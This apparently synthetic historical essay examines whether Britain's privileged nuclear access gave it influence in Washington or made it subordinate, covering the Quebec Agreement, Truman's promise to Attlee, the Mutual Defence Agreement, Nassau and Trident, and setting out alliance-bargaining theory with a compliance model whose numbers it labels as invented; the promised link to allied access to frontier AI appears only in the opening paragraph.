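# Did Privileged Nuclear Access Give Britain Influence in Washington or Make It Subordinate? The Evidence and Its Bearing on Allied Access to Frontier AI

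## What nuclear access Britain had and what historians dispute

The United Kingdom has had nuclear weapons since 1952 and American help with them since 1958. The Mutual Defence Agreement (MDA), signed that year, lets the two governments exchange nuclear weapon information and materials. Under a second agreement, from 1963, Britain gets the missiles for its submarines from the United States. The United States has no comparable arrangement with any other country. Some historians hold that this relationship gave Britain a say in American policy, and others that it made Britain afraid to oppose its supplier. Since 2023 the British government has also run an AI Security Institute that tests the most capable AI models, often before their release. It is similarly unclear whether this kind of access gives an ally influence or makes it deferential.

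Privileged nuclear access is a convenient name for what Britain received and other allies did not: American nuclear information, materials, test facilities and missiles.

### How Britain got the access

Britain began ahead of the United States. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. By September 1941 Churchill and his chiefs of staff had decided to build one, which Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes as the first such decision by any state. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British, who thought they were ahead, showed no enthusiasm. A year later they could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. The Quebec Agreement of August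 1943 brought British scientists into that project as junior partners.

Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act made passing on restricted nuclear data a crime with a maximum penalty of death, and it did not exempt Britain. In January 1947 a few British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb alone. Some exchange resumed in 1948, in return for uranium and Britain giving up the wartime terms. Hopes of a joint programme ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, was exposed as a Soviet spy.

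Britain exploded its first atomic device in October 1952. This gained it very little in Washington, since the Americans exploded a hydrogen device a month later. Barry (2017), in *The British Nuclear Program and the United States*, quotes a congressman who thought an exchange with Britain would mean "trading a horse for a rabbit". In July 1954 Churchill recommended a British hydrogen bomb, arguing in part that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power. Britain's first thermonuclear tests, in May and June 1957, gave disappointing yields of 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and further tests followed from that November into 1958.

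Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Harold Macmillan, prime minister since January 1957, wrote to President Eisenhower in October to suggest that they pool their efforts, and later that month the two men issued a Declaration of Common Purpose in Washington. Congress loosened the 1946 Act, and the two governments signed the MDA on 3 July 1958.

The treaty covered warheads and submarine reactors, while Britain obtained missiles separately and less smoothly. Macmillan cancelled Blue Streak, Britain's last home-grown ballistic missile, in 1960, after Eisenhower had offered him the air-launched Skybolt. President Kennedy cancelled Skybolt in 1962 but agreed, at a tense summit in Nassau that December, to supply the submarine-launched Polaris instead. The Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 set the terms. The governments amended it in 1980 to cover Polaris's successor, the Trident C4. They amended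 it again in 1982 to cover the larger D5, because President Reagan had decided to replace the C4 in the American fleet. Britain also carried out 24 underground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991.

American nuclear help to Britain varied over time. NonProArchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* reproduces a memo prepared for the British defence secretary in September 1987 on how easily Washington could withdraw its assistance. According to the memo, the Americans limited their help to basic technology between 1963 and 1971, while Britain had halted its own testing. It concludes that further exchange depended on "a US assessment of UK credibility".

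In 2024 the two governments made the whole MDA indefinite. Most of the treaty already had no end date, but they had been renewing Article III bis, on transfers of material and parts, every five or ten years. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) prints the old and new clauses on enriched uranium, and the main difference is that the new text omits "prior to December 31, 2024". The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024 and ended Parliament's scheduled reviews of the treaty.

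### What Britain makes, buys and controls

Britain builds its own submarines at Barrow, but they contain American components and draw on American reactor technology. The warhead it builds at Aldermaston, called Holbrook, derives from the American W76, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UKs Nuclear Inventory Fact Sheet June 2025* (2025). *A state in denial* (2008), by Plesch, a critic, gives the fullest inventory. It lists as American the missile guidance, the firing system and some of the warhead's nuclear and non-nuclear parts, and says the Aldermaston plant that makes the warheads appears to copy one at Los Alamos.

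Each of the four submarines can carry up to sixteen American-made Trident D5 missiles, which it collects from a common pool at Kings Bay, Georgia. The United States services the missiles and provides the software for targeting and firing them. Accounts differ on whether Britain owns them. The historian Suzanne Doyle writes in *The United States Sale of Trident to Britain* that Britain leases them. According to a parliamentary report that Plesch quotes, Britain takes title to missiles in the pool, though no particular missile is identifiably British. The difference matters little in practice, because the spare Tridents are kept in Georgia, whereas the spare Polaris missiles were kept in a British store in Scotland.

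The prime minister decides whether to fire Britain's nuclear weapons, as Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence director, told peers in October 2024 in evidence published as the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). Plesch reports a more candid account from Michael Quinlan, who defended the British force on strategic grounds. Quinlan conceded that Britain had no independence in procurement and that Washington could, over time, stop Britain from being a nuclear power. But he insisted that, in the last resort, London could still launch without American agreement.

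Plesch doubts even this. He argues that the Americans know roughly where the submarines are and could jam their communications. This claim is hard to check because it rests on unnamed officials and on inference from what the United States is physically able to do. He has more useful evidence on how long Britain could keep Trident working alone. A former official who had worked on buying Trident told him that the Royal Navy of the 1980s expected the system to keep working for eighteen months after an American withdrawal. If that is about right, Britain could defy Washington through a crisis but probably not for a full parliamentary term.

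Britain has also contributed material and expertise to the exchange. It sent 5.4 tons of plutonium to the United States during the Cold War. At an early technical meeting under the MDA, the American delegates called a recess after a British scientist described two of his designs, apparently because the British knew more than the Americans had expected. Still, Pitt-Rashid agreed under questioning that more material comes into Britain than goes out. He also said the arrangement had saved "a lot of money" over the decades, but declined to say how much.

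### Influence, autonomy and subordination

Both sides of this debate accept that Britain depends on American supply. They disagree about how that dependence affected policy, and people on both sides confuse the two questions.

Influence is a change in American policy towards what Britain wanted that would not have happened without British action. Early notice of a decision or a warm welcome at the White House does not count as influence. Autonomy is a state's ability to choose and carry out a policy that its supplier dislikes. Subordination is a lasting loss of autonomy, in which Britain gives up its preferred policy to protect its nuclear supply.

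A heavily dependent state can keep much of its autonomy if the supplier has its own reasons to go on supplying it. The Carter administration had such reasons, because if it refused to help, Britain would probably build its own missile and spend less on conventional forces, which would weaken NATO. Since cutting Britain off would also have hurt the United States, London may not always have had to take such a threat seriously. Britain could also be both influential and subordinate, persuading Washington on one question and suppressing its objections on another in the same year.

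To tell the cases apart, one has to ask what would have happened without the nuclear tie. This counterfactual test comes down to three questions:

1. What did each government want beforehand, going by what its members wrote or said before the decision?
2. Did its policy move?
3. Does the nuclear tie explain the move, or would money, NATO, the Soviet threat or domestic politics have produced it anyway?

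The test is needed because London and Washington agreed about most large matters for most of the Cold War, and agreement alone doesn't show who influenced whom. Plesch's treatment of Iraq shows how easy it is to get this wrong. He notes that the Blair government wanted the MDA renewed in 2004, that President Bush cited close cooperation when he endorsed the renewal, and that Bush would hardly have called the cooperation close had Britain stayed out of the war. These points may all be true, but Plesch does not show that Tony Blair would have stayed out if there had been no treaty to renew. Without that evidence, Blair is as likely to have joined the war because he wanted to as to have joined it to secure the renewal. The same caution applies to accounts that flatter Britain, because a president who did what a prime minister advised may have been about to do it anyway.

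Obedience is hardest to detect when a government gives way to what it expects its supplier to want before anyone makes a threat (anticipatory compliance), because the public record then shows two allies in agreement. Only internal papers or insiders' testimony can expose this. Plesch quotes one insider, the former Ministry of Defence official Clive Ponting, who said in the 1980s that Britain sided with the Americans when it mattered because officials were "prepared to pay that price to keep the material flowing". Ponting's remark bears directly on the third question and is stronger evidence than the argument about Iraq, but it is one man's general impression, and he names no policy that Britain dropped.

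The Nassau talks illustrate the test. Kennedy's officials saw no place for independent forces like Britain's, and they wanted any British Polaris submarines to join a multilateral NATO fleet with mixed crews and ultimate American control. Macmillan wanted the missiles for a force of his own. The American position changed when Kennedy dropped this condition and accepted a force committed to NATO that Britain could take back when its supreme national interests were at stake. Kevin Ruane, reviewing Nigel Ashton's *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Cold War* (2002), reports Ashton's finding that Macmillan got this only by threatening to walk out and make the breakdown public. The threat had force because Washington had just cancelled the missile Britain had planned to rely on, so the nuclear tie explains the result.

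That is clearly influence, but Macmillan won only better terms for the access itself. Whether the access later helped Britain change American policy on anything else is a separate, harder question, and the two sides tend not to address each other's arguments on it.

### The rival readings

One tradition credits the personal skill of British leaders, especially Macmillan. In a Gresham College lecture on his premiership, the speaker links Macmillan's success to his feel for the American character (his mother was American) and counts among the results Polaris and the "place at the nuclear top table" it brought. Brown is also sympathetic, and describes Macmillan handling Eisenhower with "a velvet touch" in the autumn of 1957. Macmillan also had a real friendship with Kennedy, who told a journalist that he felt at home with Macmillan because he could share his loneliness with him (Ashton 2022,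 *John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan*).

The view that personal rapport explains Britain's access relies heavily on Macmillan's own account. *At the end of the day* (Catterall, 2012) shows that he wrote about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis partly to rebuke opponents who had said it exposed Britain's lack of influence, and that this led him to emphasise his personal relationship with Kennedy. If rapport determined access, the two should have risen and fallen together, but the record of 1979 weighs against this. At a summit in Guadeloupe that January, James Callaghan took President Carter aside and asked about Trident. Carter said he could see "no objection". When Callaghan wrote in March to get this on paper, Carter replied without mentioning Trident and stressed that nobody should presume the outcome. Supporting the personal explanation would require cases in which a British leader talked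 the president out of a course American officials had settled on, and the president's papers show why.

Other historians prefer the word "interdependence", which Macmillan used in 1957 and which suggests that each side had something the other needed. Barry counts Edward Spiers among them. The usual evidence is British plutonium, Britain's share in warhead design, and the bases the United States wanted on British soil. *Preserving the Global Nuclear Order*, Doyle's archival study of the Trident talks, attributes to John Baylis a version of this view in which the two governments kept renegotiating the relationship as their mutual interests shifted.

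Ashton objects that the two governments never meant the same thing by "interdependence". London meant partnership, while Washington, by his account, meant more effective central control under American direction. He also notes that the American defence and research budget was ten times the size of Britain's. Both countries could still have needed the exchange, even if Britain needed it far more. But the case for interdependence would be much weaker if the United States could have ended the exchange with little harm to itself and Britain could not. That appears true for missiles. It is less clear for warhead science, since American officials have continued to tell Congress that they benefit.

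The argument that nuclear access made Britain dependent is the simplest and makes the largest claims. Plesch concludes that in return for nuclear support Britain "is compelled to support, broadly, U.S. international policy". Norman Dombey's *Britain's Nuclear Subservience* restated the technical half of the argument in 2026, after the Liberal Democrat leader had urged the prime minister to build a British missile instead of leasing new American ones. In January 1958, six months before the treaty was signed, a Foreign Office committee was already considering a paper on the dangers of becoming an American satellite. The paper predicted that the United States would demand something in return for its support, and warned that "the more we rely upon them, the more we shall be hurt" if Washington withheld it.

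Barry's student essay, a useful overview of the field, also places Andrew Priest and Andrew Scott on this side. It cites Scott on the American help that Britain sought when it upgraded Polaris. But Priest does not belong there. His *In American Hands* (2005) argues that the Polaris deal was extremely beneficial to Britain in the medium to long term and gave it "significant diplomatic weight" with the Americans and other NATO allies. Doyle groups him with Baylis. Britain could rely on American hardware and still gain politically from it, as Priest evidently recognises.

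Even a long, accurate list of American parts cannot prove Plesch's case. He needs episodes in which British ministers acted against their own wishes and gave the nuclear supply as their reason. Episodes in which Britain refused something Washington badly wanted and kept its supply would count against him. Barry describes one, perhaps without noticing that it does so. The Americans pressed Britain for years to join the multilateral fleet, and Britain largely held out and still got Polaris.

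Doyle argues that the Americans cooperated when it suited their wider policy and stalled when it did not, and that British diplomacy made less difference than either side of the older debate supposed. Her evidence is the timing of the first Trident deal. Carter wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II, his arms control treaty with Moscow, and he wanted NATO to agree on new missiles in Europe. Selling Britain a missile with several separately aimed warheads could upset both, so in October 1979 he promised to say yes later. In December Margaret Thatcher asked him in person to hurry, and he refused. A week later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the treaty stalled, which removed the main obstacle to the sale. Reagan, who cared little for arms control in his first years, quickly offered the more powerful D5. Both administrations also used the price of the missiles to extract British defence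 commitments. Doyle contrasts this with the British government's claim in 2006 that no such bargaining had ever happened.

An argument from interests can explain anything, because one can always infer afterwards that interests were aligned if Washington helped and were not if it stalled. Doyle mostly avoids this problem because she has documents in which American officials stated their priorities before they acted, and Trident ranks low among those priorities. Her reading would fail if the United States had supplied Britain even though doing so seriously set back aims that it ranked higher. Nassau comes close to such a case, given how little Kennedy's officials wanted an independent British force.

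The end of the Carter story also shows British influence, on a smaller scale. In early 1980 the White House was still putting off the sale, now for fear of seeming to overreact to Afghanistan. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, preferred to wait until 1981, after the presidential election. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, the secretaries of state and defence, answered that further delay would alarm the British and lead to damaging leaks, and on 17 March Carter sided with them. Doyle calls this ironic. Fear of what London might do brought an American decision forward by some months, but Carter had already promised the missile and no longer had a treaty before the Senate to protect.

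## What theories of unequal alliances predict

Macmillan got his way at Nassau although he depended on the Americans for a missile. The Foreign Office paper of January 1958 had predicted that relying on American help would expose Britain to American demands. Political scientists have theories for both outcomes. Theories that focus on what the weaker ally stands to lose predict that it will obey. Those that focus on what the stronger ally needs, or on how democracies treat one another, predict that the weaker ally will do better than its size suggests.

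### Why dependence might produce obedience

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of dependence as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined, among other things, how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over small countries in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade makes a state powerful. The supply effect is that imports can strengthen its armed forces. The influence effect comes from its ability to stop the trade. A partner will concede a lot to keep the trade going if it gains a great deal from it and would find replacing it slow and painful. The same trade may be a small share of the larger country's total, so that country would lose less if the trade stopped.

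One implication is that a supplier gains more power by offering generous terms, because the recipient then has more to lose. Britain's unusually good terms are therefore compatible with subordination. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, have since formalized the idea in a model of trade disputes, in which lopsided dependence on imports is a source of leverage.

In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman added a point he thought he had left out earlier, that a small country concentrates on a relationship that dominates it, while the large country is occupied with other matters. The small country may therefore work harder to escape the relationship than the large one does to maintain it. For Britain, though, escaping would have meant building its own missile, and after 1960 successive governments chose not to.

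In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow described a more voluntary bargain. He argued that unequal allies exchange different goods, whereas theorists had usually assumed that states ally to combine their strength. The weaker ally gets security, and the stronger one gets autonomy, for example through bases or some control over its ally's policies. Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* quotes Morrow's definition of autonomy: "the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo". This is broader than the ability to defy a supplier, but a state that trades some of it away will usually find its supplier harder to defy.

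Morrow tested his model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected unequal alliances to last longer than equal ones, because the weaker ally offers concessions, so a change in its military strength hardly affects the bargain. Equal allies would have to renegotiate who gets what after any such change. If he is right, the MDA's survival since 1958 is weak evidence of a partnership, since a lopsided bargain should also last.

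He also expected an ally whose forces were growing to demand more autonomy. The implication for Britain is unclear. American help made Britain stronger, which should have made it bolder, but Britain would lose part of that strength if the help stopped.

Miyaoka's study of Japan counts against a simple version of the trade. Japanese military spending rose for most of the period after 1960, and Japan took on wider duties alongside American forces. Yet the area of the American bases there changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, so Japan did not regain its autonomy by becoming more useful. One reason Miyaoka suggests is that the bases also protect Japan, since an attacker could hardly avoid drawing in the United States. It is similarly unclear whether Britain accepted American bases in return for nuclear help or wanted them anyway.

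Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two dangers that every ally faces: abandonment, in which a partner fails to give support when it matters, and entrapment, in which an ally has to fight over a partner's interests that it does not share. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, because a state that stays close to its ally to avoid abandonment has less freedom to stay out of that ally's quarrels. The less dependent side has more bargaining power, especially if its commitment is vague rather than firm.

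This balance of dependence can differ from one partner to the next. Before 1914, France tightened its alliance with Russia by increasing its own commitment, but it extracted a firmer commitment from Britain. Snyder argues that this was because France depended on Russia more than Russia did on France, whereas Britain was the more dependent partner in its relationship with France. Snyder later examined twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914 in *Alliance politics*.

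Snyder thought the European allies could disagree with the United States during the Cold War because it could not easily leave them. They depended on it directly for protection, but it also depended on them indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. He thought this was a major reason why quarrels within NATO persisted. His view is nearly the reverse of the argument that Britain, with its nuclear force at stake, must have followed Washington out of fear of abandonment.

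Nuclear help is a special case, however, because Washington could withdraw it and still defend Britain. Congress ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, and three years later the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty. British ministers could therefore have felt safe in NATO and still worried about losing American help with their warheads.

### Why the weaker ally might get its way

Robert Keohane's *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) describes how weak states gained so much from Washington. They bargained government to government, cultivated American agencies that had a stake in the alliance, and appealed to Congress and the public. American leaders' strong belief in alliances helped them, because a government that thinks it must not lose an ally has trouble threatening to leave. *Influencing the United States* (James, 2021) reworks Keohane's list from the small ally's point of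 view, sorting its tactics into bargaining, lobbying and political or institutional "bonding". Macmillan's courtship of Eisenhower looks like political bonding, and the MDA's regular technical exchanges look like institutional bonding.

Shapiro's *America's Ally Problem* (2024) applies the argument to the present. In May 2024 the Biden administration said it would stop sending Israel certain weapons, but a week later went ahead with a further $1 billion package. Shapiro blames the openness of American politics to foreign lobbying, American leaders' wish to be seen leading, and their belief that failing one ally would damage their credibility with all of them. Allies can then win concessions just by threatening a public row at a NATO summit, which is close to what Macmillan did at Nassau. *Arms for influence* (2023) similarly finds that American arms sales gave junior partners opportunities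 to influence Washington.

Some of this evidence concerns autonomy more than influence. Israel's refusal of a ceasefire showed that it could defy its supplier. The continuing aid may show that Israel had also changed American policy, but the refusal alone does not. Shapiro also makes an exception for Donald Trump, who presents toughness towards allies as a strength, so the argument depends partly on who is president.

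Thomas Risse-Kappen went further than Keohane and questioned whether allied democracies bargain mainly by comparing their power at all. Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Cooperation among Democracies*, studied the Korean War of 1950–1953, the test-ban negotiations of 1958–1963 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He found that the West European and Canadian allies had influenced American decisions on vital security matters more than most analysts assumed. He traced this influence to three mechanisms:

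- The allies shared a norm that they should consult one another in good time.
- Governments used domestic pressure as leverage, for instance by pleading that their own voters would not accept a policy.
- Officials and private groups formed coalitions with like-minded people in other countries, including inside the American government.

These cases come from the years when American supremacy in the alliance was greatest. Theories based on power would expect allies to have the least influence then, so the cases are a good test of his argument. They are less useful as support for the view that nuclear access gave Britain influence. The Korean War ended five years before the MDA, so the nuclear tie cannot explain whatever influence Britain had over the war. Canada and the other European allies did not have Britain's access, so it cannot explain any influence they had either.

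Bures (1997) raises a similar difficulty in *Cooperation within NATO*, which examines British and French challenges to American policy over Korea, Suez and the test ban, and credits both countries with influence. He gives more weight to coalitions inside Washington than to agreement among the allies. If France could build such coalitions without American warhead data, nuclear access was not necessary for building them. That access may still have helped Britain build them, because it put British and American weapon scientists in regular contact.

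### A simple model of compliance

Suppose a supplier wants a recipient to drop some policy. Let *p* be the chance, as the recipient sees it, that refusing will end the supply. Let *L* be its loss if the supply ends, and *C* the cost of complying, meaning whatever it gives up by dropping the policy. It complies when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The supplier also weighs the harm a cut-off would do to its own interests, *K*, against the benefit it expects, *G*. *K* includes lost contributions, disrupted plans or a weaker ally, while *G* arises because the recipient may change its mind and other allies may take the cut-off as a warning. The threat is credible only when *K* is less than *G*. The recipient cannot see either quantity, so *p* is its guess about how the supplier will weigh them.

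In Hirschman's influence effect, the weaker state would lose a lot if the relationship were cut off (a large *L*), while the stronger state would lose little (a small *K*). In Snyder's account, a vague commitment raises the probability of a cutoff (*p*). Keohane's small allies do well because the stronger state would lose a lot by cutting them off (a large *K*). Risse-Kappen's norms would increase that loss further by making threats between democracies look improper.

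The numbers in this example are invented and on an arbitrary scale. The recipient would lose 20 by dropping the policy, and it sees a 0.3 chance of a cut-off if it keeps the policy. With a domestic programme that could replace most of the supply after a delay, it would lose 40 in a cut-off. Its expected loss from refusing is then 12, which is less than 20, so it refuses. Without the programme it would lose 100 in a cut-off, so its expected loss is 30 and it complies. The supplier's threat is the same in both cases, but the programme raises the threshold at which the recipient gives way from a 0.2 chance of a cut-off to 0.5.

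So far, the supplier stood to lose 10 and gain 25 from a cut-off, so its threat was credible. Now suppose the recipient also hosts a base worth 30 to the supplier and would close it in response. The supplier would then lose 40 to gain 25, and its threat would no longer be credible. The recipient therefore lowers its estimate of the probability of a cut-off to 0.05 and refuses the supplier's demand, even though it is as dependent on the supplier as before.

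| Invented case | Chance of cut-off | Loss if cut off | Expected loss | Cost of complying | Recipient's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a domestic alternative | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 20 | refuses |
| Without one | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 20 | complies |
| Without one, but hosting a base | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 20 | refuses |

So far the base has protected only the recipient's autonomy. To gain influence, the recipient has to get the supplier to change its policy. Suppose the supplier asks for a second facility, also worth 30 to it, and the recipient asks in return for a policy change that would leave the supplier 10 worse off. If the supplier thinks there is an even chance that the recipient will refuse the facility without the change, it expects to lose 15 by keeping its policy, so it agrees to the change. The recipient can refuse fairly safely because the first base still protects it.

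Threatening to close the first base would be much riskier, because once it had closed the supplier would again lose little by cutting off supply. New requests from the supplier should therefore give a dependent ally more influence than favours it has already granted. Washington's request to use Christmas Island, a British-controlled Pacific site, for nuclear tests in 1962 was of this kind.

A supplier can also weaken its own threat by demanding too much. The Adam Smith Institute's *British Grand Strategy and Hedging in Europe*, an essay in favour of a larger British nuclear force, points out that compliance loses its appeal when it seems likely to bring further demands. If giving way now meant making an equal concession later, the loss from complying would double to 40, and even the recipient with no alternative and no base would refuse. A sensible supplier would therefore make few demands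 and state their limits.

### What the record should contain

If the model is roughly right, Britain should have influence when Washington wants something new from London. It should also have influence when American officials disagree, since London can then strengthen one side, as it did over the Trident sale in early 1980. If the nuclear tie explains this influence, Britain should also have done better than allies without the tie, especially on nuclear questions, where its scientists and officials had something to contribute.

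American pressure should work best when Britain is about to buy, because Washington loses less by declining a new sale than by breaking an agreement on which its own programmes may partly rely. British deference should also have grown after 1960, when the cancellation of Blue Streak removed the domestic alternative.

If the United States cut off support, Trident would probably keep working through a short crisis. Nuclear leverage should therefore affect slower decisions, such as those on defence budgets and arms control, more than decisions taken over a few days.

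Washington could also delay an answer or withhold a design rather than cut Britain off completely. Delaying or withholding does the supplier little harm, so the recipient has to take the possibility seriously, but it also harms the recipient less than a cut-off would. A recipient facing an even chance of losing 10 has an expected loss of 5, so it would make a concession worth 4 to avoid that risk, but not one worth 20. The record should therefore contain more delays than ultimatums, and pressure should win mostly small concessions.

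In this model, a recipient that can see refusal is too risky normally complies before the supplier makes a demand, so there may be no visible pressure. Open threats occur mainly when one side has misjudged the other, which means that a count of threats is largely a count of misjudgements. The count will be low both where nuclear supply had no effect on the recipient's behaviour and where it secured full compliance.

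This makes the idea easy to misuse, because a lack of evidence can seem to confirm it. The obvious alternative explanation is that the two governments wanted the same things. The Adam Smith Institute essay quotes the political scientist David Lake, who argues that Washington had little reason to manipulate British politics after the war because British preferences were already close to its own and the two main parties differed little on foreign policy. It also cites James's conclusion that "American influence over British grand strategy has been greatly exaggerated".

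Fear of losing the nuclear supply should still leave a different pattern from agreement with Washington. If British officials were afraid, some early drafts should contain proposals that were later removed to protect the supply, and London should have been more cautious just before a missile deal than just after one. If they agreed with Washington, there is no reason to expect their caution to vary with the timing of missile deals.

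Theory cannot supply the size of any of these quantities. British ministers may have thought a cut-off likely, and given way to avoid it, when no American official was considering one. Theory also cannot settle how far Washington could make nuclear help depend on British conduct in an unrelated field, a practice known as linkage. The American officials who ran the exchange may have valued it too much to let colleagues threaten it in disputes over trade or the Middle East. The terms of the agreements also matter. A long notice period, for example, would give the recipient time to look for an alternative and so reduce its loss.

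## What say the written agreements gave Britain

British leaders first obtained a written say over the American bomb in 1943, two years before it existed. The promises they collected over the next two decades varied considerably in strength. A consent right means one party may not act without the other's agreement. Consultation is a promise to inform or hear an ally before acting, but the ally cannot stop the action. An ally has physical control if nobody can fire the weapon without equipment the ally holds.

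### The Quebec clause

Britain gained its first and broadest right in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb "against third parties without each other's consent" (full text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). Each country also needed the other's consent to share information with anyone else. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain could take from atomic energy after the war.

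The consent clause was applied once. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the joint committee overseeing the project that Britain agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. This gave the Americans the consent they needed, though Wilson also said that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with Truman in Berlin. Churchill had already accepted, in a note agreed with Roosevelt at Hyde Park in September 1944, that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Because Britain consented, it is unknown whether a refusal would have stopped the attack.

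Britain got little from the other promises it received during and just after the war. The same Hyde Park note, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), provided for full collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt told no one in his government about it, according to Brown, and it had no effect. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee invoked it to ask for help with plutonium plants, Truman answered that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him they meant more. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the American side of this exchange. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily over uranium, where they gained,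 but much less readily where Britain would gain. By then the McMahon Act was closing off most of what he wanted.

The consent clause survived until Congress heard of it. In 1947 the administration had to tell the new congressional committee on atomic energy that Britain could veto use of the bomb and was receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while the American programme ran short. Many in Washington regarded the bomb as the final guarantee of American security, and Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were very disturbed that a foreign government could forbid its use. They pressed for the veto's removal. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, explained to them that the clause came partly from a British fear of reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe.

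*Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Vandenberg warning that he would feel obliged to seek conditions on Britain's long-term aid if Lovett failed to get the clause scrapped and the uranium moved. That aid was the Marshall Plan, so he was linking a nuclear dispute to Britain's economic recovery. But he was speaking to two American officials, and the memorandum doesn't show whether anyone passed the warning to London.

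The negotiators agreed a settlement known as the modus vivendi on 7 January 1948. It cancelled the wartime agreements except for those on procuring uranium and a few other matters. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the congressional committee that the British delegates had arrived with cabinet instructions not to ship "a single pound" of their 3,200-ton stockpile. They went home midway through the talks and returned ready to agree. The United States got the Congo's entire uranium output for two years, plus most of the stockpile beyond what Britain needed for current operations.

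In return Britain got technical exchange in nine agreed areas, a continuing joint committee and enough ore to keep its own programme going. Lovett described the exchange as "heavily loaded in our favor". He had reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to persuade suspicious legislators to accept the deal, but Arneson later conceded in an internal paper that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked.

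Lovett later remarked that one of the main reasons for the modus vivendi had been "to kill the Quebec agreement". *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011), the fullest study of what followed, quotes the remark in its notes. The British had traded away a veto they had no means of enforcing, since the United States had all the bombs. But the timing was poor, because Britain was becoming the likeliest target for Soviet retaliation. In the summer of 1946 the two air forces had secretly and informally arranged for American atomic strikes on the Soviet Union from English airfields, as Ken Young describes in *The American bomb in Britain* (2016).

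### Truman's word

American bombers came to Britain during the Berlin crisis of 1948, with no explicit rule about their use. After the Korean War broke out, the US Air Force began sending atomic bomb casings to British bases but kept the nuclear cores in the United States. On 30 November 1950, Truman told a press conference that there had always been "active consideration" of using the bomb in Korea. Attlee flew to Washington the following week.

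An American position paper predicted that Attlee would want consultation, and probably a right of agreement, before any use of the bomb. It recommended "that no commitment be made restricting the action of the U.S." But on 7 December, after a private talk with Attlee, Truman told the assembled delegations that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. Truman refused, saying that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down". *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records the exchange. Jessup made only one copy and marked it as left out of the official account.

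The advisers recovered their position within a day. On 8 December Truman withdrew to his office with Lovett, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and others to settle the wording of the communiqué. Lovett reminded them how badly the senators had taken the Quebec clause. In the sentence they agreed on, Truman expressed only a desire to keep the prime minister "at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation. The British accepted it. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic matters, said that he drafted the sentence, though Acheson's memoirs credit the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks.

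The Americans then asked the British to delete Truman's original promise from their minutes, saying the president had since corrected himself. British officials removed the passage from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files, so the two governments held different official records of what Truman had promised.

Truman never ordered a nuclear strike in the rest of his presidency, so his promise was never tested by a decision to use the bomb. In March 1953, after Truman had left office, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, asked the new administration to renew the assurance. He wanted no publicity and said he was not seeking a veto. Arneson advised John Foster Dulles, the new secretary of state, that Truman's assurances could not be considered binding on the government "either at the time or subsequently", according to the State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases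 and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953). Eisenhower declined to repeat them. He and Dulles wanted to keep their freedom of action and feared that other NATO members would ask for the same assurances.

Attlee had therefore persuaded Truman, but not the rest of the American government. Privileged nuclear access does not explain Truman's agreement, because Britain had hardly any in 1950. The Canadians had also asked for consultation, and they received the same promise to keep their prime minister informed.

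### Airfields, telephones and keys

British ministers did better when they asked only about the airfields. In September 1951 Herbert Morrison, then foreign secretary, told Acheson how bad it would be if Britain learned that its bases had been used only after a bomb had fallen. The State Department's *US-UK Consultation on Atomic Warfare* (1951) records that Acheson saw "no difficulty" about consulting Britain before using them, but would not go further. He said that if the Soviets bombed Chicago, the United States would go ahead and retaliate, and that if a president was asked whether any agreement prohibited him from using the bomb, he had to answer no.

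That autumn the two governments agreed that the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Churchill, back in office, read this formula to the Commons in December, and he and Truman published it in their communiqué of 9 January 1952. There was no treaty, and almost thirty years later a defence minister told Parliament that the agreement "was not reflected in any formal document", as Hansard's *United States Forces* (1981) records.

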